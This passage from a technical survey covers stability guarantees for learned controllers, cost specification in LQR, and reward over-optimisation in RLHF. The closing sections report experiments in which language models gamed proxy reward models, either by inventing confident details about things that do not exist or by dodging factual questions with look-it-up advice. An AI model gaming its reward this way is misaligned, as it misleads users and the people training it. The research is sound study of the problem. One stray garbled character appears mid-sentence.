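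Compounding errors are less of a risk for policies that choose from a list, such as the next word in a text or the next move in chess. A learner can match a discrete choice exactly most of the time, whereas its continuous actions almost always differ slightly from the ones it copies. For discrete choices, earlier theory shows that errors grow at most polynomially with the horizon.

### Why the gain margin does not help

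The experts in the linear pair have wide gain margins. If one factor multiplies both actions, the first loop stays stable for any factor from 0 to 1.88 and the second for any from 0 to 2.11. Neither expert is an LQR law, because each clears a deviation in a single step, which LQR with a positive weight on effort would never do on these plants. Their margins are still wider than those of many discrete LQR loops.

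On the first plant, the compromise learner's gain on x₁ is −0.25, which is 18% of the expert's −1.4. If a weak motor reduced the expert's whole action to 18%, the loop would remain stable, because the reduction would also restore most of the natural coupling between the two states. The learner destabilizes the loop because it weakens the response to x₁ but copies the response to x₂ in full.

A weak motor reduces every command in the same way, but a learner's error depends on the state. Two states that call for the same action can lie in different parts of the training data, and the policy may be accurate at one and wrong at the other. The one-state examples could not show this difference because, with a single state and a single action, any linear error in the policy also multiplies the action by a constant factor.

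A learner that uses K + E instead of K changes the closed loop from A − BK to A − BK − BE, which is also what the correct gain K would produce on a plant with the matrix A − BE. An imitation error therefore has the same effect as an error in the plant's coefficients, and the standard margins guarantee no fixed tolerance for such errors. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the learned policy makes the actual plant exponentially stable, the error in operation is at most a constant multiple of the imitation error. A designer who knows the dynamics could restrict training to such policies, but recordings of the expert do not generally contain enough information to identify them.

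## Stability guarantees for neural network controllers

Completing the square gives the LQR designer both a control law and a Lyapunov function, V = xᵀPx, whose decrease along every trajectory proves the law stable. Training a neural network produces a control law but no Lyapunov function. Randomly scaling the actions during training can widen the stability margins but does not guarantee them. A guarantee requires a Lyapunov function for the trained network and a proof that the function decreases at every state and under every error the designer wants to cover. Designers can restrict training to networks for which such a function provably exists, check a candidate function over a region of states, or limit the network to choosing among control laws that already share a Lyapunov function.

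### Training under a margin constraint

Gain and phase margins are part of US airworthiness regulations, so a neural network that flies an aircraft will need them too. In *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) train networks with a guaranteed disk margin, which covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase.

Their method separates the linear parts of the loop from everything else. A neural network consists of weighted sums, which are linear, and activation functions, which are not. Common activation functions such as tanh and ReLU take a number v and return a number w that lies between 0 and v. Whatever the exact curve, it follows that

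w(v − w) ≥ 0.

An inequality like this, built from squares and products of an element's input and output, is called a *quadratic constraint*. The stability proof uses the constraint in place of the curve.

Take the plant dx/dt = x + u and a very small network, u = −2x − 3w with w = tanh(x). For V = x²,

dV/dt = 2x(x − 2x − 3w) = −2x² − 6xw.

With v = x, the constraint gives xw ≥ w², so dV/dt is at most −2x² − 6w². V therefore falls everywhere except at the target, and the state returns there from any starting point. The same proof would work for any activation function whose output lies between 0 and v.

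Errors in the action enter the proof in the same way. Junnarkar and colleagues add an unknown element to the loop and assume only that its output, squared and summed over time, is at most α² times the same sum for its input. This allows nonlinear and time-varying errors as well as the linear ones in the usual definition of the disk margin. With several states, V becomes xᵀXx, and all the conditions combine into one matrix inequality. If a computer finds a positive definite X and non-negative constraint multipliers that satisfy this inequality, the network has the required disk margin. In the small example, the multiplier was the 6 in front of xw.

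A stable loop can fail this test. Suppose the network is u = −1.5x + w₁ − w₂, where both hidden units compute tanh(x), so their outputs cancel and dx/dt = −0.5x. The constraints treat each unit separately, so they also allow w₁ = x with w₂ = 0, for which the state grows. No X can therefore satisfy the inequality, and training excludes this controller even though it stabilizes the loop.

Training alternates between a reinforcement learning step, which changes the weights to increase the reward, and a certification step, which searches for an X and multipliers that certify the new network. If the search finds none, the certification step replaces the network with a nearby one that has a certificate. This *projection* is hard to compute directly because the inequality multiplies the unknown X by the unknown weights. Junnarkar and colleagues change variables so that most of these products disappear,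 which leaves a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard software can solve. Its solution gives X, and the certification step then holds X fixed and finds the closest certified weights.

They tested the method in simulation on a cart carrying a flexible steel rod, one metre long, with a small weight at the tip. The controller measures the position of the tip and pushes the cart. They required a gain margin of at least 3 dB, which here means stability for gain factors between about 0.70 and 1.43, and a phase margin of at least 20 degrees. LQR guarantees much larger margins, but only when the policy reads the full state. The controller earned up to 1 point per millisecond for a small state and up to 1 for a small force, so it could earn at most 4,000 in two seconds. The rewards below are averages over three training runs.

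| Controller | Guaranteed margins | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two unconstrained neural networks | none | about 3,000 each |
| Certified neural network | 3 dB and 20° | about 2,250 |
| Certified linear controller | 3 dB and 20° | about 1,500 |

With the same guarantee, the network closed half of the reward gap between the linear controller and the unconstrained networks. However, the reward is a doubtful measure of control. A controller that never pushes receives the full point for effort at every step, at least 2,000 in total, which is more than the certified linear controller received. It would also let a moving cart drift away, which the margin constraint rules out. Certification may therefore reduce the reward partly because it requires the controller to stabilise the cart at all.

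The certificate also applies to a simpler plant than the one in the simulator. Junnarkar and colleagues certified the margins for a rigid rod with two state variables, to demonstrate design with a simplified model, but trained the network on a flexible rod with four. The disk margin does not cover this difference. With the masses in their model, very fast pushes move the tip of the flexible rod about an eighth as far as the tip of the rigid one, and in the opposite direction. This gives an error factor of about −0.13, well outside the certified range. The evidence that the network works on the flexible rod is its reward in simulation.

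Later work extends the guarantees or makes them easier to enforce. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (2026) trains networks together with certificates of robust dissipativity, which limits how much an energy-like quantity can grow in response to a disturbance. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) covers networks whose hidden units feed back into one another, so that each output solves an equation that might have several solutions or none. After every training update, a simple projection keeps the sum of the absolute values of each unit's feedback weights below 1. This ensures that the equation has exactly one solution, but stability still needs a separate certificate.

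Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, start from a quadrotor controller that is already stable and add the output of a *contracting* network, one in which the effect of past inputs fades over time. The architecture makes the network contracting whatever its weights, so ordinary training preserves this property without projection. The network's input is the difference between the state that a model predicted and the state that the drone reached. If the model is exact, this difference is the disturbance and doesn't depend on the network's output, so the network adds a bounded signal to a stable system without creating a new feedback loop. If the model is wrong, the difference does depend on the network's output, which creates a second feedback loop, as happened when a Kalman filter used the wrong motor strength. Stability then requires a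 limit on how strongly the network responds to its input.

### Checking a Lyapunov function over a region

Quadratic constraints work best when the plant is mostly linear. For a strongly nonlinear plant, designers can keep the exact equations and accept a guarantee over a limited region. They often represent the Lyapunov function V by a second neural network. V must be zero at the target. Everywhere else, it must be positive and decrease along every trajectory. For a closed loop dx/dt = f(x), V decreases when ∇V · f(x) < 0, where ∇V is the gradient of V. If these conditions hold throughout a set that no trajectory can leave, the set lies within the region of attraction, the set of states from which the closed loop returns to the target.

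Training can enforce these conditions only at sampled states, so a separate program, a *verifier*, has to check the states in between. It calculates an upper bound on dV/dt over a box of states. If the bound is negative, V falls everywhere in the box. If not, the verifier splits the box and repeats the calculation on each piece.

For the cubic plant with the linear law u = −3x, for example, the closed loop is dx/dt = x³ − 2x, and V = x² gives dV/dt = 2x⁴ − 4x². For x between 0.5 and 1, the first term is at most 2 and the second at most −1, so the upper bound on dV/dt is 1, which is too loose to show that V decreases. Splitting the interval at 0.75 gives upper bounds of −0.37 on the left and −0.25 on the right. Both are negative, so these two calculations prove that V decreases at every state between 0.5 and 1.

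This procedure fails near the target because dV/dt is zero at x = 0, so the bound on any interval that includes that point cannot be negative. Verifiers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the target and prove only that the state reaches that neighbourhood. The number of boxes is a more serious obstacle. Dividing each axis into ten pieces gives 100 boxes for two state variables and a trillion for twelve.

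α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier, passes linear upper and lower bounds through the layers of a network on a graphics processor and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. It took first place in the 2026 contest that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They nevertheless write that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

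Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, extended α,β-CROWN to the derivatives in ∇V · f. They trained the controller and V together, guided by a theorem of Zubov that describes a function that stays below 1 exactly on the region of attraction. The current V therefore indicates which states probably lie inside the region and which outside, and they drew training samples from both groups. Purely random sampling fails because the region can be tiny (less than 1% of the training domain for the cart-pole). In a second stage, they searched for states that violate the conditions and trained on those.

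| Plant | State variables | What they established | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and other small systems | 2 | V falls throughout the certified region | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | V falls throughout the certified region | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | The state never leaves a certain set | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | Over a million simulated runs converged | no proof |

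The certified region for the cart-pole had about 330 times the volume of the best earlier one. dReal, the tool that many earlier studies used, took between two minutes and eleven hours on the two-state systems.

For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues proved that V decreases throughout an extremely thin shell around the set. No trajectory can therefore cross the shell outwards, but this doesn't prove that the drone ever reaches its target. A search of a larger region found no violations, which is encouraging but not a proof. For the twelve-state quadrotor, longer searches often still found violations. These don't prove that the controller is unstable, since a different V might have worked.

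*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent program that uses the fact that a network of ReLU units is piecewise linear. The network divides the state space into regions with flat sides, and V has a constant gradient within each region. The program lists all the regions and checks them in parallel. To show that V is positive in a region, it only has to check V at the corners. Because ∇V is constant in each region, the only nonlinear part of the decrease condition is the plant with its controller, which the program bounds by splitting, as other verifiers do.

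Hyperlyve took 11 seconds to learn and verify V for a pendulum with a neural network controller. It took 53 minutes for a two-joint robot arm with four state variables and a controller of four 64-unit layers. Checking the arm's finished V took Hyperlyve 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, did not finish within an hour. The largest system, an epidemic model with ten state variables, took 77 seconds but had no neural network controller. Hyperlyve can verify existing controllers but cannot yet design them.

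Yarbrough and colleagues also proved that checking a piecewise linear V is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known algorithm can rule out violations in polynomial time in every case. Better software will therefore let verifiers handle more states on particular plants, but it probably won't make verifying large plants routine.

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) report that training a controller and a Lyapunov function V together from random weights often fails. They first train the controller to imitate an LQR law for the linearised plant, then fit V to that controller, and then train both together. They also compared several neural forms of V with the quadratic xᵀPx, the form LQR provides. The table shows the area they could certify after extending the check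 beyond the training region, averaged over five runs.

| Plant | Best neural V | Quadratic V |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 821 | 324 |
| Vehicle following a circular path | 24 | 56 |

For the vehicle, the quadratic form certified more than twice the area that the neural V did, in less than half the time. A neural V can follow the shape of the true region more closely, but this flexibility doesn't guarantee a larger certified region. The pendulum was also an easy case in one respect, because its motor could deliver eight times the maximum torque from gravity.

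All three studies assume the plant's equations are exact, so their certificates include no gain margin. For control-affine plants, in which the action enters linearly, a designer could establish one with two runs of the verifier. When a factor g multiplies the action, dV/dt is a linear function of g at each state. If it is negative at both g = 0.8 and g = 1.2, it must therefore be negative for every factor between them. In the cubic example with V = x², the condition holds for all deviations up to 1 as long as g exceeds 2/3. Delays and hidden states are harder to include because they add state variables, which quickly make verification impractical.

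### Choosing among certified controllers

A network that only selects a control law needs no certificate for its own weights. *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026) builds a library of 81 control laws for a simulated quadcopter and trains a network to pick one every tenth of a second.

A quadcopter's dynamics are nonlinear, but its controller can cancel the nonlinearity by calculating which thrust and torques will produce a desired motion. If the model is exact, the tracking error then follows linear equations. This error has 14 components: the errors in position, velocity, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration along three axes, plus those in the yaw angle and its rate. The 81 control laws differ in how fast they remove these errors.

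It isn't enough for each law to be stable by itself. Each would have its own Lyapunov function, and a switch could come at a moment when the newly relevant function is high. Badly timed switches can make an error grow even though every one of the laws would remove it if left running. Tsai and colleagues therefore looked for a single matrix P that works for the whole library:

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≤ −Q for i = 1, …, 81,

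where Aᵢ describes the closed loop under law i and Q is positive definite. With such a P, V = zᵀPz pulls the error z inwards whichever law is active. The planned path disturbs the error slightly, but if the path is smooth enough, z can't leave a certain ellipsoid. The order of the choices makes no difference. Even the random choices that a reinforcement learner makes while exploring are safe, and the reward needs no penalty for leaving the safe set.

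The network is a deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward for each available control law and normally picks the one with the highest estimate. The quadcopter had to fly just over a metre by a deadline and then hover. The network's choices gave an average hover error of 1.09 centimetres, 18% lower than the 1.33 centimetres from using the library's middle law throughout. In another 700 runs, Tsai and colleagues started the quadcopter at various points inside the ellipsoid, some close to the boundary, and used fixed, learned or random choices. The quadcopter stayed inside the ellipsoid in every run.

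They then compared this network with one trained on a library covering a wider range of speeds. Each law in the wider library was stable by itself, but the same search found no common P. Each cell below gives the percentage of runs that stayed within physical safety limits, then the percentage that met the deadline.

| Condition | Fixed certified law | Learned choice, certified library | Learned choice, uncertified library |
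|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Sensor noise | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100 / 100 | 100 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
| Wrong mass, inertia and motor strength | 100 / 20 | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 6.5 |
| Delay of 60 ms | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 2 / 81.5 |
| Errors, noise and delay with 1.5 m/s wind | 100 / 10 | 100 / 12.5 | 0 / 0 |

The certificate assumes an exact model, no delay and no motor saturation, so the proof does not cover the rows after the first, which report simulation results. No policy stayed safe at a delay of 100 milliseconds.

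The difference at 60 milliseconds may have arisen because the uncertified network chose laws that were too fast for the delay, and may have little to do with the common Lyapunov function. The fastest laws in the uncertified library act 1.6 times as fast as the fixed law, which in a linear loop divides the tolerable delay by 1.6. Since the fixed law worked at 60 milliseconds and failed at 100, laws of that speed should begin to fail at a delay between about 38 and 63 milliseconds. Testing an equally fast library with a common P would separate the two explanations.

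The advantage of learning also shrank outside the ideal model. With the wrong mass, inertia and motor strength, the hover error in runs that reached the target was 5.0 centimetres under learned choices and 3.9 centimetres under the fixed law. In wind, the learned choices missed more deadlines. The certificate kept training safe under ideal conditions, but it did not steer the network towards laws that also work under other conditions.

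### Comparing the guarantees

| | Margin constraint | Verified Lyapunov function | Certified library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant model | Linear, with any nonlinear parts bounded by quadratic constraints | Exact nonlinear equations | Exact nonlinear equations that the controller can cancel |
| Largest plant with a neural network in the loop | 2 state variables in the certificate, 4 in the simulator | 4, or 6 for staying inside a set | 14 |
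| States covered | All | A region, except close to the target | A region |
| Errors covered | All gain and phase changes within the disk | None, unless the check includes them | None in the plant model |
| Performance lost | About a quarter of the reward | Not measured | None compared with the uncertified library |

The library handles the largest plant because its proof doesn't involve the network. The inequalities for P concern 81 linear systems, and the network that chooses among them can be any size. But the network can use only what the designer has put in the library, which limited its benefit in this case to about two millimetres. Only the margin constraint reproduces the kind of tolerance that LQR provides, and its proof covers a nonlinear plant only as far as the designer can bound the nonlinear parts.

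This last limitation is familiar in flight control. Gaudet (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets*, points out that a nonlinear system can be unstable at some flight condition even though its linearised version passes the stability checks. The cubic plant under u = −3x is a simple example because its region of attraction is limited. Gaudet expects the problem to be more common at hypersonic speeds, where the aerodynamics are more nonlinear. The real aerodynamics may also differ considerably from the model, which weakens any argument based on stability margins. Engineers therefore run many randomised simulations before a flight test, and they can do the same for a neural network.

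Gaudet's simulations also suggest how much performance a designer may give up to keep the usual linear checks. A standard missile autopilot came within 25 centimetres of a manoeuvring target in 70% of runs. The figure rose to 80% when a trained network adjusted the autopilot's gains, and to 95% when a network replaced the autopilot entirely. Of the two network versions, only the gain-adjusting one could go through a certification procedure like today's, provided the designer limits the adjustments to keep the linear margins adequate. Gaudet did not impose such limits in the simulations, and they might reduce the 80%.

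## Objectives that the weights specify only in part

The margins and certificates described so far hold for the designer's cost, even if it doesn't describe what the operator wants. In LQR, we can calculate exactly what happens when the cost leaves something out. The same calculation helps explain the training of language models, whose objective comes from samples of human judgement.

### Deviations that the cost does not register

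With r = 1, the optimal controller for dx/dt = x + u stabilises the system with a gain above 2 for any positive q, but does nothing and lets the state diverge when q = 0. The gain jumps from 2 to 0 because the horizon is infinite, so however small a positive q is, a growing deviation eventually adds more to the cost than any finite control effort. With q at one millionth and a starting deviation of 1, it takes 7.6 seconds for doing nothing to accumulate more cost than applying K = 2, and by then the uncontrolled deviation has reached 2,000.

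At q = 0, the Riccati equation 2P − P² = 0 has the roots 0 and 2. Software that looks for the stabilising root returns P = 2. The resulting control law stabilises the loop, but it is not optimal for the cost as written, which does not require stability.

With several states, *detectability* rules out this failure. It requires that every motion that adds nothing to the cost die out by itself. Murray's frictionless cart is detectable even with no weight on velocity, because a moving cart changes its position, which is weighted. A system with two separate unstable states and a weight only on the first is not detectable. Its optimal law holds the first state at its target and lets the second diverge, at a finite total cost.

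Detectability protects only against neglected motions that persist or grow. Suppose the plant is

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + 10u,

with a weight of 3 on x₁, none on x₂ and r = 1. The neglected state decays by itself, so the plant is detectable, and the optimal law is u = −3x₁. The loop is stable and has the usual margins. But correcting a deviation of 1 in x₁ drives x₂ to −7.5 before it returns. If x₂ were the load on a wing, the controller could break the aircraft while meeting every guarantee.

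### Discounting

A discount factor γ makes later costs count for less, which can make it optimal to leave a plant unstable. Recht explains that reinforcement learning uses discounting partly for convenience, because it gives the value function a simple equation.

Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, show the effect by rescaling the variables. For the plant x⁺ = ax + bu, multiply the state and the action at step t by γ^(t/2). The discounted cost of the original variables is then the ordinary cost of the rescaled ones, which follow

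x̂⁺ = √γ·a x̂ + √γ·b û.

LQR with discount factor γ is equivalent to ordinary LQR for a plant with √γ·a and √γ·b in place of a and b. The usual theory guarantees that the rescaled state decays to zero, but the actual state may still grow by any factor below 1/√γ per step. At γ = 0.99, this allows growth of up to about 0.5% per step.

Take a = 1.004. The deviation grows by 0.4% per step, but √0.99 × 1.004 is 0.999, so the rescaled plant is stable without any control. Solving the Riccati equation shows how small a weight on deviation leaves such a plant unstable. For a above 1, the optimal law fails to stabilise the plant whenever

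qb²/r ≤ (a − 1)(1/γ − a).

The formula agrees with an example in *discounted infinite horizon lqr* (2017), where a = 2 and b = q = r = 1, and the loop is unstable for every γ up to 1/3. It also shows that discounting can leave the loop unstable only when the plant's own instability is slow, because any positive weight stabilises the plant if a is at least 1/γ.

For a = 1.004, γ = 0.99 and b = 1, the limit on q/r is only 0.000024, but it is higher when b is small, as it is when a controller acts often. Suppose dx/dt = 0.4x + u and the controller acts every 0.01 seconds, so that a is 1.004 and b is about 0.01. If the cost is counted once per step, the limit on q/r is 0.24. At q/r = 0.1, the optimal policy slows the growth of the deviation but does not stop it, raising the doubling time from 1.7 to 4.1 seconds.

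With more states, discounting can make the optimal law destabilise a plant that is stable without control. De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give an example with two states, one action and positive weights on both states and the action. Both of the uncontrolled plant's modes shrink by 3% per step. Under the optimal law, the closed loop is stable for γ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12 and stable again above 0.12.

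Several papers give conditions that rule such cases out. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) covers general nonlinear plants. It assumes that the actions can control the plant and that deviations from the target show up in the cost. Then, for any bounded set of starting states and any small neighbourhood of the target, a discount factor close enough to 1 brings the state into that neighbourhood. Stronger assumptions give convergence to the target itself. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to plants with random disturbances, where the state keeps returning to a region instead of settling.

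Gaitsgory and colleagues offer a condition that is easier to check. Let g be the cost of the current step under the optimal policy. Since V(x) = g + γV(x⁺),

V(x⁺) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − g]/γ.

Therefore, if V stays below C times g for some constant C smaller than 1/(1 − γ), V falls at every step, which proves stability. At γ = 0.99, C must be smaller than 100. In the example with 0.01-second steps and q/r = 0.1, V is 151 times g, so the test correctly fails to prove stability.

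A loop can be stable without passing such tests. In the two-state example of de Brusse and colleagues, the loop is stable for every γ above 0.12, but an earlier condition establishes this only for γ of at least 0.97, and their new condition only for γ of at least 0.30. If the plant is known, one can calculate whether the closed loop is stable. The conditions are useful to a learner that has estimated V but has no model of the plant.

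Choosing γ very close to 1 would avoid most of the trouble, but Recht reports that large discount factors make learning methods brittle, so practitioners tune γ for performance. De Brusse and colleagues also note that a small γ can let a learner work with less data. Where the optimal law does not stabilise the plant, they search for a nearly optimal law that does, and in their examples the extra cost is small. This makes stability a separate requirement, as it was for the software that returned P = 2.

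### What "optimal" says about a control law

The return-difference inequality behind the LQR margins also determines which stable laws are optimal for some choice of weights, as Kalman showed in 1964 for plants with one action. For dx/dt = x + u, the law u = −Kx is optimal for some weights whenever K is above 2, and the weの ratio is then q/r = K² − 2K. Both K = 3 and K = 51 are therefore optimal, for ratios of 3 and 2,499, although the second law corrects deviations 25 times as fast. Calling a law optimal without naming the cost establishes that it is stable and has the LQR margins, but not that anyone would want the result.

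This weak sense of "optimal" is still useful. In *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020) fitted linear policies to noisy recordings of an expert controlling a known plant, and required each policy to be optimal for some Q and R. In a test with four states and two actions, fitting without this constraint sometimes produced policies with infinite cost when there were few recordings. The constrained fit never did, even though its weights may have differed from the expert's.

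Palan and colleagues point out that behaviour doesn't determine the quadratic cost, "even up to a scale factor". A small heating problem shows why. Let x₁ be the deviation of a heater's temperature from its target and x₂ that of the room, with

dx₁/dt = u

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂.

One operator cares only about the heater and minimises ∫(x₁² + u²) dt. Another cares about the room and the gap between the two deviations, and minimises ∫(x₂² + (x₁ − x₂)² + u²) dt. The second integrand minus the first is −2x₂(x₁ − x₂), which is the rate of change of −x₂². Its integral over all time is the square of the room's starting deviation, which no action can influence. Both operators therefore get the same law, u = −x₁, and watching the heater would not show which objective an operator has.

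The difference appears when the plant changes. If the room loses heat twice as fast, so that dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂, the first operator's law is still u = −x₁, but the second operator's becomes u = −0.80x₁ + 0.18x₂. Weights inferred from behaviour on one plant can reproduce that behaviour exactly and still give the wrong law on another.

Extra information can remove the ambiguity. An observer who knew that Q was diagonal could rule out the second operator's cost. A deadline also helps. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) proves that, for a task of fixed length with at least two more steps than the plant has states, the full sequence of closed-loop matrices determines Q. In the heating example, a deadline makes the two costs also differ by the square of the room's final deviation. The actions influence that deviation, so the two control laws diverge as the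 deadline approaches.

### Language models and the KL penalty

Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the objective usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it was before this stage:

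average reward − β KL(π‖π_ref).

The *KL divergence* is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses that the trained policy π produces. It is zero when π and the reference model π_ref agree, and it grows as π produces responses that π_ref would rarely give. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

The connection with LQR is exact for a simple kind of policy. Suppose both policies draw one continuous action from a Gaussian distribution with the same variance σ², as in the learning algorithm of Neshaei Moghaddam and colleagues, and let their means be m and m_ref. Then

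KL = (m − m_ref)²/(2σ²).

If the reference mean is zero, β times this is a penalty on the squared mean action, with r = β/(2σ²). For several actions, R is β/2 times the inverse of the covariance matrix. On a linear plant with the reward −qx², the LQR law for weights q and r gives the best mean action. The random part of the action only adds a constant to the cost. If the trained policy could choose its own variance, the variance would be smaller but the mean law would not change.

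As in LQR, only the ratio of the weights matters, since doubling both the reward and β leaves the optimal policy unchanged. However, the effort penalty in LQR is zero only when the action is zero, whereas the KL penalty is zero when the policy matches the reference. If the reference has mean −K_ref x, the penalty applies to departures from that law, so the standard gain margin covers errors in the departure, not in the whole action. If the reference stabilises the plant and the reward is constant, the optimal policy is the reference itself and therefore remains stable.

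*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness that uses no reference model. Training remained stable with the penalty, but the bonus gave erratic results across model sizes, including severe exploitation of the reward model at 2.8 billion parameters. The Gaussian case suggests a reason. A Gaussian's randomness depends only on its variance, so a bonus for randomness does not penalize the mean action.

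Text is not Gaussian, but the general optimum is also known. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) derives it by moving the reward inside the logarithm. With the normalising constant Z written out,

average reward − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*), where π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z

and r(y) is the reward of response y. This has the same form as completing the square: a constant minus a term that is never negative and vanishes only for the best policy, π\*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as tilting the reference model towards high reward. If one response scores 1 more than another, its odds against the other rise by a factor of e^(1/β). This is about 7 at β = 0.5 and almost 500 million at β = 0.05. Two responses with equal rewards keep their old odds.

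The stability theorem does not carry over with the formula. The LQR margins concern a state that might diverge and an action that might be weaker than intended. Neither problem applies to a language model's response, which has a limited length and contains each token exactly as the model chose it. The main risk is instead that the reward is wrong, because π\* is optimal for the given reward whether or not that reward is right.

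β alone also doesn't keep the policy close to the reference model. The reference model has a KL penalty of zero, so the optimal policy's KL divergence from it is at most the policy's gain in reward divided by β. For a gain of 1 and β = 0.005, that limit is 200 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), enough to allow responses that the reference model would practically never produce.

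### Measuring over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* occurs when training keeps raising the learned reward but no longer brings results closer to what people want. Detecting it requires a more accurate measure than the reward model itself. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced an experimental setup in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people and labels the data for smaller "proxy" models. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), true performance typically improved at first, then often got worse, although larger proxies and more data reduced the problem.

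Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a more detailed version in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained Qwen and Llama language models of one to two billion parameters, each against a Qwen proxy and a Llama proxy. They matched the two proxies' accuracy at 79.8% on held-out preferences. The gold reward was the average score from two reward models with eight billion parameters each. Training ran for 600 steps at β = 0.005, with three runs for each pairing.

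The researchers calculated how much of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. They also asked each model 300 ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about 300 things that do not exist, such as studies, laws and towns.

| Language model | Proxy | Proxy gain without gold gain | Invents details | Leaves factual questions unanswered | Answers correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
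| Qwen, before | none | | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama, before | none | | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher rewards to confident details, and models trained on it invented such details almost every time, though they had often done so before training. The Llama proxy gave higher rewards to answers that looked diligent, and models trained on it mostly explained how to look up the answer instead of giving it. The two proxies had the same measured accuracy but led to nearly opposite behaviour, so a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor guide to what training will exploit.

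Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion followed a different pattern. The proxies rewarded such answers about as much as others, although the gold reward was much lower, and the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions hardly changed in training. The formula for π\* predicts this, because when the reward doesn't distinguish between answers, their relative odds stay the same as in the reference model. An omission from the reward therefore preserves an existing fault rather than changing the policy, as a mistaken preference would.

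Gold reward levelled off without collapsing. In one run with Qwen as both model and proxy, it peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. In an exploratory run with the penalty's weight β lowered to 0.001, gold reward fell 0.067 standard deviations from its peak, compared with at most 0.007 when β was 0.01 or 0.05. These differences are small and come from single runs.

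The gold reward is also an incomplete measure. In all four pairings it was higher at the end of training than at the start, but the share of factual questions answered correctly fell. Those questions differ from the training prompts, which may partly explain why the two measures moved in opposite directions. Still, the measured 41% to 66% is the disagreement between two stand-ins for what a person would want, and the shortfall from what the person would actually want could be larger.

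### Retuning after observation

Designers routinely adjust the weights after a simulation, so nobody expects the first set to be right. This works well for LQR because, if every unstable motion affects the cost, each trial law stabilises the model, whatever the weights. Each new law also comes from a formula, so a bad choice in one round does not affect the next. Even so, Palan and colleagues note that the process can be slow and expensive, and that it may be impossible to write a cost that reliably produces "comfortable" driving.

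Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the equivalent for language models. They trained a 410-million-parameter model, collected new comparisons of its responses from a gold reward model, retrained the proxy and repeated this for four rounds. The proxy and gold rewards grew closer with each round. In the first round, gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive at that divergence. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in every variant they tried.

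Wolf and colleagues got the best results by keeping the comparisons from all rounds and restarting each round from the original model. When they continued from the latest model instead, it often could not recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward. A trained policy can therefore still show the effects of weights that the operator has already corrected.

Retuning also depends on noticing what is wrong. In these experiments, the gold model labelled every comparison by the same standard later used to judge the result. A human rater who doesn't know that a study is invented may prefer the response that describes it in detail, and the next reward model will learn the same mistake. Slow failures are equally easy to miss. An hour-long test will reveal the problem if a discounted controller lets a deviation double every four seconds, but not if the doubling takes a month.

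Correcting a visible symptom can make the overall result worse. Responses grew longer as Wang and colleagues trained Qwen against the Qwen proxy, so they added a length penalty, much as an LQR designer would add a weight. The penalty shortened responses to 152 tokens, but it also reduced how often independent judge models preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's, from 67% to 60%. Rewarding the lower of the two proxies' scores gave 61%.

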